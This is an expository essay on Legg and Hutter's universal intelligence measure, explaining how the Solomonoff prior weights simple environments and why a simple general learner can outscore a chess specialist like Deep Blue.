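# Why a Solomonoff prior favours simple tasks, and whether general intelligence must handle trivial environments

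## Agents, environments and the measurement of simplicity

A measure of general intelligence gives a single score for how well a system performs across many different tasks. Psychologists measure people's intelligence with batteries of test questions. For machines, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a weighted average of performance over every task a computer could set. They took the weights from earlier work on prediction by Solomonoff (1964), who in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* gave each pattern a probability that depends on the length of the computer programs that generate it. This gives simple tasks large weights and complicated ones tiny weights. The result can seem odd at first, because a program that plays chess better than any human but cannot learn which of two buttons gives a reward may score below a crude learner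 that masters the buttons and plays chess terribly. Whether this is a flaw in the measure or a fair account of generality depends on how one defines a task, success and simplicity.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all describe an individual that interacts with something outside itself, has a goal, and cannot know in advance everything it will encounter. Legg and Hutter informally summarise intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This summary doesn't mention memory, reasoning or language. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are, so a machine that succeeds by means no human has would still qualify as intelligent.

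Most of the difficulty is in defining "wide range". If one agent wins at chess and fails at a guessing game, and another does the reverse, we can't say which is more intelligent until we decide how much each game counts.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The formal set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from rewards. Two parties take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation together with a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, the environment responds with the next observation and reward, and the exchange builds up a history:

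$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

An agent, written $\pi$, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Neither definition depends on internal workings, so the agent could be a lookup table or a person pushing buttons. Researchers also call an agent a policy when only its behaviour matters.

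An agent learns what counts as success from the reward. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which would exclude dogs, for example. Animal trainers use treats instead, and Legg and Hutter use reward in much the same way. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments. Each environment therefore includes its own goal, so "environment" and "task" can mean the same thing.

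Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show when the environment tosses two 50-cent coins. A correct guess earns both coins, and a wrong one earns nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess "one". If each coin instead lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one head with probability $2p(1-p)$, so two heads become more likely than one when $p$ exceeds 2/3. An agent that keeps count would then eventually switch to "two", while an agent that always guesses "one" would earn less than it could. The fair and biased games are different environments, but no agent can tell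 which one it is in after two or three rounds.

Adding up the rewards looks like the obvious way to score an agent, but the result depends on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. The standard remedy is to discount, that is, to shrink each reward by a constant factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95 an agent in effect plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any such horizon is too short for some task, and because they wanted one definition of intelligence, where discounting would give them a different one for every choice of factor. They put the burden on the environments instead, and admitted only those whose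 rewards can never total more than 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply the total reward it can expect:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,], \qquad 0 \le V_\mu^\pi \le 1.$$

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because a player can keep winning dollars forever. Paying $2^{-k}$ dollars in round $k$ fixes this. With fair coins, always guessing "one" then has a value of 0.5, and always guessing "two" has a value of 0.25. But half of the money is available in the first round and seven eighths in the first three, so an agent that needs twenty rounds to notice a bias gains almost nothing from noticing it. A slower schedule that pays $1/(k(k+1))$ dollars in round $k$ also adds up to 1, and it leaves nearly 5 percent of the money for after round 20. Each environment's payment schedule therefore affects how much patience and learning are worth in it.

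### Why environments need weights

Legg and Hutter wanted the widest range of environments they could sensibly define, so they chose all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These include random environments such as coin tosses, because a short program can calculate the odds even though no program can predict the tosses. A wider range would include environments with no finite description, and nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one of those.

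There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that dividing a finite total equally among infinitely many items gives each a share of zero. If each share were instead the same positive number, the total would be infinite.

To decide how to weight environments, Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone shown the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but anyone who answers 58 in an intelligence test loses the mark. An agent in an unfamiliar environment constantly faces this kind of choice, because many environments are consistent with any short history. If simple environments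 carry more weight, an agent that bets on simple explanations will do well on average, which is the behaviour Legg and Hutter wanted to reward. The argument assumes that betting on simplicity is intelligent, and the weighting provides no independent reason to think so.

### Program length

Using Occam's razor in a formula requires a numerical measure of simplicity. A string of a trillion zeros is very long, but a short program can print it by looping a trillion times and outputting a 0 each time. The number one trillion takes 40 bits to write in binary, and the loop adds a little more. A string of a trillion digits from coin tosses, such as 111010110000010..., is different. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string itself can print it, so a program that contains the whole string and copies it out is close to the shortest possible.

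The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $U$ is the computer that runs the programs and $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$. The phrase "a trillion random digits" is short but, as Rathmanner and Hutter note of a similar example, incomplete as a description, because it fits a vast number of strings and a program has to produce exactly one.

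*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows by counting that random strings have no short programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-c} - 1$ programs shorter than $n - c$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the string itself. For $c = 10$, this is fewer than one string in a thousand.

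Complexity is defined for strings, but an environment is a rule, so Legg and Hutter number the environments in a fixed list and define the complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, as the complexity of its number. The size of the number does not matter. Legg (2008) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that $2^{1000}$ is enormous but easy to describe, whereas a far smaller number made of 100 random bits contains more information. Low complexity therefore means only that an environment has a short description. The environment may still be difficult for an agent, since a few lines of rules can define a very hard game.

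This measure of simplicity depends on the choice of $U$, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer given a description of it. There are infinitely many such machines, and program lengths vary between them as they do between programming languages. For any string, however messy, one can design a machine on which its complexity is 1, in effect by wiring the string into the hardware.

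The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on machine $U$. A second universal machine $U'$ can imitate $U$ if it first receives a suitable program $q$, a sort of translator. Feed it $q$ followed by $p$ and it prints $x$, so

$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + l(q).$$

The translator is the same for every $x$, and a second translator works in the opposite direction, so changing the machine can shift $K$ by at most a constant number of bits. A shift of a few hundred bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could dwarf a complexity of twenty bits. The theorem sets no general upper limit on the constant.

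There is also no program that computes $K$. Bédard's proof adapts an old paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer than twenty. Suppose a program $M$ could compute the complexity of any string. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, use $M$ to check each one, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. It would contain $M$, some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to include. If $M$ and the instructions came to 50,000 bits, a program of roughly 50,040 bits would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so $M$ cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer $M$, because the million can be replaced with a larger number, and the bits needed to write a number grow far more slowly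 than the number itself.

One can approach $K$ from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. But a still shorter candidate may be running without having printed anything yet, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, notes that however long one has searched a sequence for regularities, ten more minutes might reveal one. People who need actual figures use file compressors, which give a rough upper estimate.

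### Feeding coin flips to a computer

Program length entered the subject through Ray Solomonoff's search for a general theory of prediction from evidence. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis as data come in, but not a way to choose the starting probability, or "prior". According to the biographical article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960 and later introduced what is now called Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow at about the time of the report.

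Solomonoff's construction is easy to picture. Take a universal machine and flip a fair coin for each bit of its input, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$, so every extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine ends up printing it, which means adding up the chances of all the programs that do so:

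$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Bédard describes this as replacing a monkey at a typewriter with a monkey at a computer. If the typewriter has only the keys 0 and 1, a monkey that types a trillion characters produces all zeros with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, the same as for any other string of that length. At the computer, the monkey only has to type the looping program. If that program is 200 bits long, the probability is at least $2^{-200}$, which is still tiny but at least $2^{999{,}999{,}999{,}800}$ times larger.

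If any program could have arbitrary symbols added to its end and still print the same output, every program would have infinitely many padded copies, and the total probability would be infinite. Solomonoff's measure had this problem. Allowing only programs that mark their own end solves it, because no valid program is then the beginning of another, and the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1.

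Since many programs print the same string, $P(x)$ is larger than $2^{-K(x)}$, the contribution of one shortest program. The two differ by at most a constant factor, by the coding theorem, which *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) restates as part of the standard theory. One can therefore drop the sum over programs and work with $2^{-K}$ directly. Legg and Hutter do this for environments. They give each environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and define an agent's universal intelligence score as the sum of weight times value over all environments.

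Hutter had already used these weights in the late 1990s to define an ideal agent called AIXI. An agent that knew its environment exactly could examine every possible future, work out which course of action has the highest expected reward, and take the first step. AIXI plans in the same way, but it replaces the known environment with a mixture of all computable environments, each weighted by $2^{-K}$. As the history grows, environments that fit it badly lose influence on the mixture, and AIXI's plans change to match. Nobody can build AIXI, because the mixture is uncomputable and the search has no limit. It can also fail badly. Legg retells Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none ever, with no way back from either. AIXI would have to guess which to take, as would any other agent without inside knowledge, so it remains the theoretical maximum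 on the scale that Legg and Hutter's score formalises.

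## How the Solomonoff prior spreads its weight over tasks

Infinitely many environments cannot share the weight equally, so any measure of this kind has to favour some of them, but this doesn't determine which. For example, one could number the environments and give the $i$-th the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights add up to 1, but they favour whichever environments happen to come early in the list. Legg and Hutter wanted a better reason for favouring an environment, and they based it on the agent's situation.

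### What an agent has to guess

An agent with only a short history is in the position of someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial that gives 58 looks like a freak, but rearranging it shows how easily anyone can make more of them:

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48 \;=\; 2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4).$$

The product in brackets is zero for the first four numbers and 24 for the fifth. If we replace the 2 in front of it with any number $c$, the sequence still starts 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with $10 + 24c$. So for every possible fifth number, there is a formula that produces it and also fits the first four. Anyone who answers 10 is therefore relying on a preference for the simple rule $2k$.

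Intelligence tests often depend on this preference. In Raven's progressive matrices, a widely used test, each question shows a short sequence of shapes, and the right answer is the one that the simplest fitting pattern predicts. Legg and Hutter conclude that the ability to use Occam's razor is part of intelligence.

A measure of intelligence can reward the use of Occam's razor only on average, because the razor sometimes fails. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". After a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but they still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the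 player knew.

The weights $2^{-K}$ make the score favour saying "Yes" in round 13. A program for the game with the gun needs roughly everything in a program for the ordinary game, plus the exception and the number 13. If those additions take 20 extra bits, the ordinary game has about a million times the weight. Saying "No" in round 13 forfeits one note in the ordinary game, while saying "Yes" forfeits the last seven notes in the game with the gun. After weighting, the loss from saying "Yes" is much smaller.

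Under the weights $2^{-K}$, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Occam's razor doesn't by itself require this rate, but Legg and Hutter call it the natural choice because each bit has two possible values. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast Occam, who would keep only the simplest theory that fits the observations, with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who would keep every theory consistent with them. Another advantage of the weights is that they respect both principles to a degree, because simple environments get more weight but every computable environment gets some.

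A program can approach $2^{-K}$ from below by finding shorter and shorter programs. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a survey, proves that any rival weighting that a program can approach from below, and that adds up to at most 1, exceeds $2^{-K}$ by at most a constant factor. The proof uses a machine that randomly picks a program from a list of all random-output programs and runs it. If it picks the rival's program one time in a thousand, it produces every output at least a thousandth as often as the rival does. Up to a constant factor, then, $2^{-K}$ gives every environment, including the complicated ones, at least as much weight as any such rival does.

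### No free lunch

Some critics think that a measure of general ability is hopeless. Legg and Hutter answer one of them, Edmonds, who appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems show that if every problem of some type counts equally, all algorithms perform equally well on average.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a no-free-lunch result for classification, the task of labelling new items after seeing some labelled ones. Suppose there are ten pictures, each labelled "cat" or "not cat", and an algorithm has seen nine of the labels. Only two of the 1,024 possible ways to label the pictures match those nine labels, and they differ on the tenth picture. If all 1,024 are equally likely, any algorithm has a 50 percent chance of being wrong about the tenth. With $m$ possible labels, the error rate is $(m-1)/m$, the same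 as for random guessing. Lattimore and Hutter find the assumption of equal likelihood absurd. Under it, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Legg and Hutter reply to Edmonds that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply because their weighting isn't uniform. This is correct but incomplete because, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, some non-uniform weightings give no free lunch either. For example, suppose "cat" is the likelier label for the first nine pictures, while a separate fair coin toss decides the tenth. The weighting isn't uniform, but the first nine labels still don't help predict the tenth. So a defender of the measure has to show that the Solomonoff prior in particular lets some methods do better than others on average.

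Lattimore and Hutter analyse an algorithm that labels strings of $n$ bits as 0 or 1 under a Solomonoff prior. The algorithm sees the labels of all but a fixed number of the strings. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it makes a constant guess that does no worse than chance. The rule "label everything 1" has a short description however large $n$ becomes, so it keeps at least a fixed share of the prior. If a rule matches the known labels but gives a 0 to some hidden string, its description must specify where, and the weight of such rules shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm's expected error is therefore below one half for large enough $n$.

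They call their own result "extremely weak", and it is, because the whole guaranteed advantage comes from one pattern. They also doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under a Solomonoff prior without good training data. Their result concerns classification, where a guess doesn't affect what comes next, whereas an agent's actions do. Legg and Hutter concede that some more general theorem might limit what computable agents can score, though they knew of none. So the no-free-lunch theorems don't refute the measure, but that doesn't show that good learners score much higher than bad ones. How much higher they can score depends on how the prior spreads its weight over tasks.

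### Counting the complicated environments

An environment of complexity 10 outweighs one of complexity 110 by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. But there are vastly more environments of complexity 110, so together they could still carry significant weight.

A crude count gives far too many. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. If each were the shortest program for a different environment, the environments of complexity $n$ would have a combined weight of $2^n \times 2^{-n} = 1$, and the total over all $n$ would be infinite. This can't happen, because programs have to mark their own ends, which uses up bits and keeps the total at or below 1. The right count is about

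$$N(n) \approx 2^{\,n-K(n)},$$

where $N(n)$ is the number of environments with complexity at most $n$, and $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$ itself. The sign $\approx$ here means "up to a constant factor" that depends on the reference machine. The proof has two halves, one showing that there are at least this many and the other that there are at most this many.

For the lower limit, one can adapt a construction that *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses for a related purpose. The construction is a program in two parts. The first part is the shortest program for the number $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits. After reading it, the machine has both $n$ and $K(n)$, the length of what it just read, so it can follow instructions to read exactly $n - K(n) - c$ more bits and print them. The constant $c$ leaves room for those instructions, so the whole program fits into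 $n$ bits. The second part can be any string of the right length, so at least $2^{n-K(n)-c}$ strings have complexity $n$ or less. Each string also defines a different environment, for example one that rewards only an agent that types in that string. This adds only a fixed number of bits, so the lower limit holds for environments too.

For the upper limit, consider the quantity $N(n)\,2^{-n}$ and add it up over all $n$. An environment of complexity $k$ enters the count at $n = k$ and stays in it for every larger $n$, so it contributes

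$$2^{-k} + 2^{-k-1} + 2^{-k-2} + \cdots = 2 \times 2^{-k},$$

which is twice its weight. The sum is therefore twice the total weight of all environments, and so at most 2. A program can also approach each $N(n)\,2^{-n}$ from below, because finding a shorter program for an environment can only raise the count. After division by 2, then, these quantities form a weighting of the whole numbers of exactly the kind that the theorem in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* covers. It follows that $N(n)\,2^{-n}$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, and multiplying both sides by $2^n$ gives the upper limit.

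Nearly all the environments in this count have a complexity within some fixed number of bits of $n$, since lowering $n$ by ten or twenty bits cuts the count drastically. Call these environments level $n$. Each weighs about $2^{-n}$, so the level as a whole weighs about

$$2^{\,n-K(n)} \times 2^{-n} = 2^{-K(n)}.$$

The two exponentials have cancelled. What remains depends on how many bits it takes to describe the number $n$, and numbers take few bits to describe. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which has ten digits. To mark where the number ends, we can put its digit count in front. Ten is 1010 in binary, so we write each of those bits twice to get 11001100, then add 01 to mark the end of the count. The full description takes 8 + 2 + 10 = 20 bits. In general, this scheme takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, and $K(n)$ exceeds that by at most a constant.

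| Complexity $n$ | Weight of one environment | Bits to write $n$ | Weight of the whole level, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | 15 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-301}$ | 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-301{,}030}$ | 32 | 1 in 4 billion |

The last column leaves out the machine's constant factor, so one shouldn't take any single entry literally. The rate of decline matters more. From complexity 100 to complexity 1,000, the weight of a single environment falls by a factor of about $10^{271}$, while the minimum for the level falls by a factor of 32.

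The decline is also uneven. Some huge numbers have very short descriptions, so their levels get more weight than the levels around them. If a 40-bit program can print $2^{1000}$, the level at $2^{1000}$ has a weight of at least $2^{-40}$, which is more than the weight of a typical level whose number has only 50 binary digits.

### Why no program can find the cut-off

The sum of the minimum weights of all levels above some complexity $N$ is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of digits in $N$. Halving this sum requires doubling the number of digits, which means squaring $N$. Starting from a cut-off of 100, the sum halves when the cut-off reaches 10,000, again at 100 million, and again at $10^{16}$.

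The true tail shrinks even more slowly, and eventually stays above any computable function that tends to zero, including ones as slow as $1/\log\log\log N$. This follows from the level weights.

Suppose somebody had a program that took any number $k$ and returned a cut-off, $f(k)$, such that all the environments with complexity above $f(k)$ together weighed less than $2^{-k}$. Now pick a level $M$ just above that cut-off. The number $M$ has a short description, namely "run the cut-off program on $k$ and add a few". Apart from a constant, this takes only the bits needed to write $k$, and doubling every digit as above keeps that to about $2\log_2 k$. Level $M$ therefore weighs at least some constant times

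$$2^{-2\log_2 k} = \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

But level $M$ lies beyond the cut-off, where the total weight was supposed to be less than $2^{-k}$. For $k = 100$, a weight of roughly $10^{-4}$ would have to fit within a total of about $10^{-30}$. The constant may be tiny, but it doesn't change with $k$, and $2^{-k}$ is smaller than $1/k^2$ by any given factor once $k$ is large enough. So the program can't exist.

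Andreev studies the same quantity for whole numbers: the point beyond which the remaining terms of the sum add up to less than $2^{-n}$. He relates it to the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Each is the largest number that a halting machine of a given size can print. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, and so does Andreev's cut-off point. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) connects them with running times, since the largest number of complexity at most $m$ is, give or take a few bits in $m$, the longest time that any program of up to $m$ bits runs before halting. With a list of cut-offs, one could therefore tell how long to wait for a program before concluding that it will never halt, which no general method can do.

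The weights sum to a finite total, so for any share below 100 percent, such as half or 99.99 percent, some finite set of environments holds at least that share. The cut-off for each share is a definite number. Somebody might work it out for one particular machine and one modest share, but no procedure can give a valid cut-off for every share.

### Do a few simple environments dominate?

Many discussions of Legg and Hutter's measure assume that a few simple tasks determine the score. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) defends an alternative in which environments vote on which agent is smarter. He objects that Legg and Hutter's score is "almost completely determined" by environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments have a complexity above 100.

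The first half of the objection is right, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits and infinitely many environments. The second half doesn't follow from anything Alexander says. Each environment beyond 100 bits weighs less than $10^{-30}$, but the level weights show why looking at individual weights isn't enough.

The number 100 also has no definite meaning until a reference machine is specified. If any universal machine is changed so that every program must start with 100 extra zeros, it remains universal, but all complexities rise by 100 bits and no environment has a complexity of 100 or less. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of agents stays the same. Alexander's figure may well be about right for some machines, but he offers no calculation for any.

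*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) makes the more careful claim that the small cases determine most of the prior's mass. If "most" means more than half, some finite set of environments does hold most of the weight, and one can always choose the simplest ones. This doesn't specify how small those cases are, and the paper's examples show that their size can vary widely.

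Hernández-Orallo considers programs written in characters of a fixed length, with one character reserved to mark the end. Four-bit characters allow 16 possibilities, 15 of them for content. Each extra character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the combined weight at each length falls by only a sixteenth. If every program describes a different task, those of up to 100 bits hold about 80 percent of the total weight. With 12-bit characters, the combined weight falls by only one part in 4,096 with each extra character, and programs of up to 100 bits hold about 0.2 percent of the total. He observes that the weights then look almost uniform over the first thousand bits.

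He concludes that the weights of the levels form a geometric series, with each weight a fixed multiple of the one before. This holds for his character codes, but I don't think it can hold for $K$.

A series like that would give tasks a finite average complexity, but in a footnote Hernández-Orallo himself cites an earlier proof that the average under $2^{-K}$ is infinite. It is infinite because multiplying each level's weight by its complexity $n$ gives terms of at least a constant times $1/(\log_2 n)^2$, and these add up without limit. Most of the weight can still lie on simple tasks, just as a lottery can have an infinite expected prize although nearly every ticket wins very little.

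A better argument that simple tasks matter throughout the range starts with a task in which one of two buttons gives a reward. Suppose the environment also displays a fixed random picture that has nothing to do with the buttons. The picture might add a million bits to the description. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* proves that describing two things together takes at most the sum of their separate complexities, plus a constant. So the versions of the button task with all possible pictures have a combined weight of at least a constant times the weight of the plain task. The same reasoning applies if we count only very complex pictures and compare them with the tail. Every simple task therefore reappears among the complex environments with irrelevant detail added, and its share of the tail is at least proportional to its own weight. An agent collects the rewards in these environments too if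 it learns the buttons and isn't confused by unfamiliar pictures.

Comparing two agents doesn't require the exact cut-off. An agent's value in each environment lies between 0 and 1, so the environments beyond any given complexity can change the difference between two agents' scores by at most the combined weight of those environments. If one agent leads on the simpler environments by more than that, the more complex ones can't reverse the ranking. If the lead is smaller, the ranking may depend on environments too complex for anyone ever to list.

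## Comparing a specialist with a simple general learner

As a formula, the universal intelligence score that Legg and Hutter give an agent $\pi$ is the sum of weight times value:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

No value exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, note that the sum equals the agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others. Suppose a machine picks an environment at random, with probability equal to its weight, and runs it without telling the agent which one it picked. If the weights add up to less than 1, the machine sometimes picks none, and the agent gets no reward. The score is the total reward the agent can expect before the draw.

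The environment has to be drawn at random. Alexander proves that no single deterministic environment can serve as an intelligence test for deterministic agents. For any agent that does well in it, another agent can ignore everything it observes, play the same actions in the same order, and earn just as much reward. A memorised sequence only works if one knows the environment in advance.

Nobody can compute the score of a real system, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. But researchers can sometimes argue that one agent scores higher than another without knowing either score. Legg and Hutter do this for a ranked series of agents, from one that presses buttons at random up to AIXI.

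### The ladder of agents

An agent that picks every action at random does worse than any agent except one that is trying to fail. It learns nothing, but its score is still above zero, because Legg and Hutter don't allow negative rewards and some environments give positive rewards whatever the agent does. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, discuss a variant that removes this advantage. It allows rewards from −1 to 1 and uses a reference machine on which flipping the sign of every reward never changes an environment's complexity. An agent that ignores its rewards then loses in each sign-flipped environment exactly what it gains in the original, so it scores 0.

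Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high value in chess and a low value almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

The third agent, the table learner, is much simpler. For each observation it has seen, it keeps the average reward that followed each action. When the observation comes up again, it takes the action with the highest average reward 90 percent of the time and a random action the other 10 percent. It doesn't remember the order of events, and it doesn't plan.

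Legg and Hutter describe a simple environment in which the table learner does badly. The agent has two actions, "up" and "down", and nothing to observe. In round $k$ it gets $2^{-k}$ if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate. But the table learner can only compare the average reward after "up" with the average after "down", which doesn't help when the reward depends on switching. While it favours one action, it chooses that action about 95 percent of the time, and it earns nothing each time it repeats an action.

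The fourth agent, the two-step learner, solves this by keeping separate averages for each recent history. It can learn that "down" earns a reward after "up" and that "up" earns one after "down". Legg and Hutter's version records the last two rewards as well as the last two actions and observations. Taken literally, that version would not work in this example, because a reward of $2^{-k}$ is different in every round, so no history containing a reward occurs twice. The learner does work if it leaves the size of past rewards out of its records.

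Memory isn't enough in the next environment, a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$, or climb, which gives none. From the top it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and sliding in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$. If the first action is round 1, resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3. An agent that only looks at the next reward will nevertheless rest, because resting gives an immediate reward and climbing doesn't. Even if the table learner climbs by chance, it will probably choose "rest" at the top and then wrongly record the reward for sliding as a reward for resting.

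The fifth agent has the two-step learner's memory but chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward over the next two rounds. It therefore gives up a small reward to get the larger one that follows. One can extend the memory and planning further, and AIXI ranks above all such agents. Legg and Hutter don't place humans in this ranking. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses, which might not help in an arbitrary complicated environment.

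The order of the learners is plausible, but Legg and Hutter don't prove it. They say that the two-step learner adapts to any regularity that the table learner can adapt to, and so in general has a higher value. But a bigger table takes longer to fill. With two actions and two possible rewards, the last two rounds can go 16 different ways, so the two-step learner may need 32 averages where the table learner needs 2. If the same action is always rewarded, the extra memory only slows the two-step learner down. The table learner can also do worse than chance, for example in an environment that keeps its own copy of the learner's averages and rewards only the action they don't favour. There the table learner would get about a twentieth of the available reward, and the random agent would get half. For the order to hold, environments like these must have less total weight than the ones where learning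 helps. This seems likely, since they need extra instructions, but nobody has added up the weights.

### Why the table learner outranks Deep Blue

The comparison with Deep Blue involves much larger differences in weight. A program for a chess environment must contain the rules, a way to detect the end of the game, and an opponent. Alexander treats each opponent as a separate environment, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and dummy moves forever after the game ends. All this takes many bits, so each chess environment has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter observe that Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities in some of the most basic environments, which have the largest weights, while the table learner can. They conclude that the table learner scores higher and consider this reasonable because "our aim is to measure a machine's level of general intelligence".

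They give no numbers, but a simple condition shows how large the effect is. Suppose a generalist leads a specialist by $d$ in one environment of complexity $j$. Now give the specialist the best possible results in $m$ other environments, each of complexity $k$ or more: it earns 1 in all of them and the generalist earns 0. Everywhere else they do equally well. The generalist gains $d \cdot 2^{-j}$ and loses at most $m \cdot 2^{-k}$, so it has the higher score whenever

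$$d \cdot 2^{-j} > m \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

If the general learner leads by 0.1 in one environment of complexity 10, that lead adds about $10^{-4}$ to its weighted score. Perfect play in 1,000 environments of complexity 100 adds about $10^{-27}$ to the specialist's score. The specialist would need perfect play in about $10^{26}$ such environments to catch up.

The gap in complexity doesn't have to be nearly this wide. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

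$$k - j > \log_2(m/d),$$

and for $m = 1{,}000$ and $d = 0.1$ the right side is about 13.3. A gap of 14 bits is therefore enough for a slight edge at one simple task to outweigh total mastery of a thousand complex ones. The condition does need a finite list of complex environments, though. An agent that did better across a fixed share of all of them might still win, because their combined weight shrinks very slowly.

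Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, treats the same fact as a defect. A single simple environment can count for more than all environments above some level of complexity put together. "This is not the way we judge human intelligence", he writes. He's right about human tests, which usually give at least as much credit for a hard question as for an easy one. But nearly everyone who takes such a test can already learn which of two buttons gives a reward, so a question about it wouldn't distinguish between them, though it does distinguish the table learner from Deep Blue.

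### A world with four tasks

A toy world with four environments makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In "up pays", pressing "up" always earns that round's money and pressing "down" earns nothing. In "down pays", the rewards are reversed. The third environment is alternation and the fourth is chess. Suppose the first two each have a complexity of 4 bits, alternation has 6, and chess has 40, which is surely far too low for a game with rules and an opponent.

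| | Weight | Chess specialist | Table learner | Two-step learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up pays | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Down pays | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Alternation | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Chess | $2^{-40}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.070** | **0.127** | **0.131** |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.698 |

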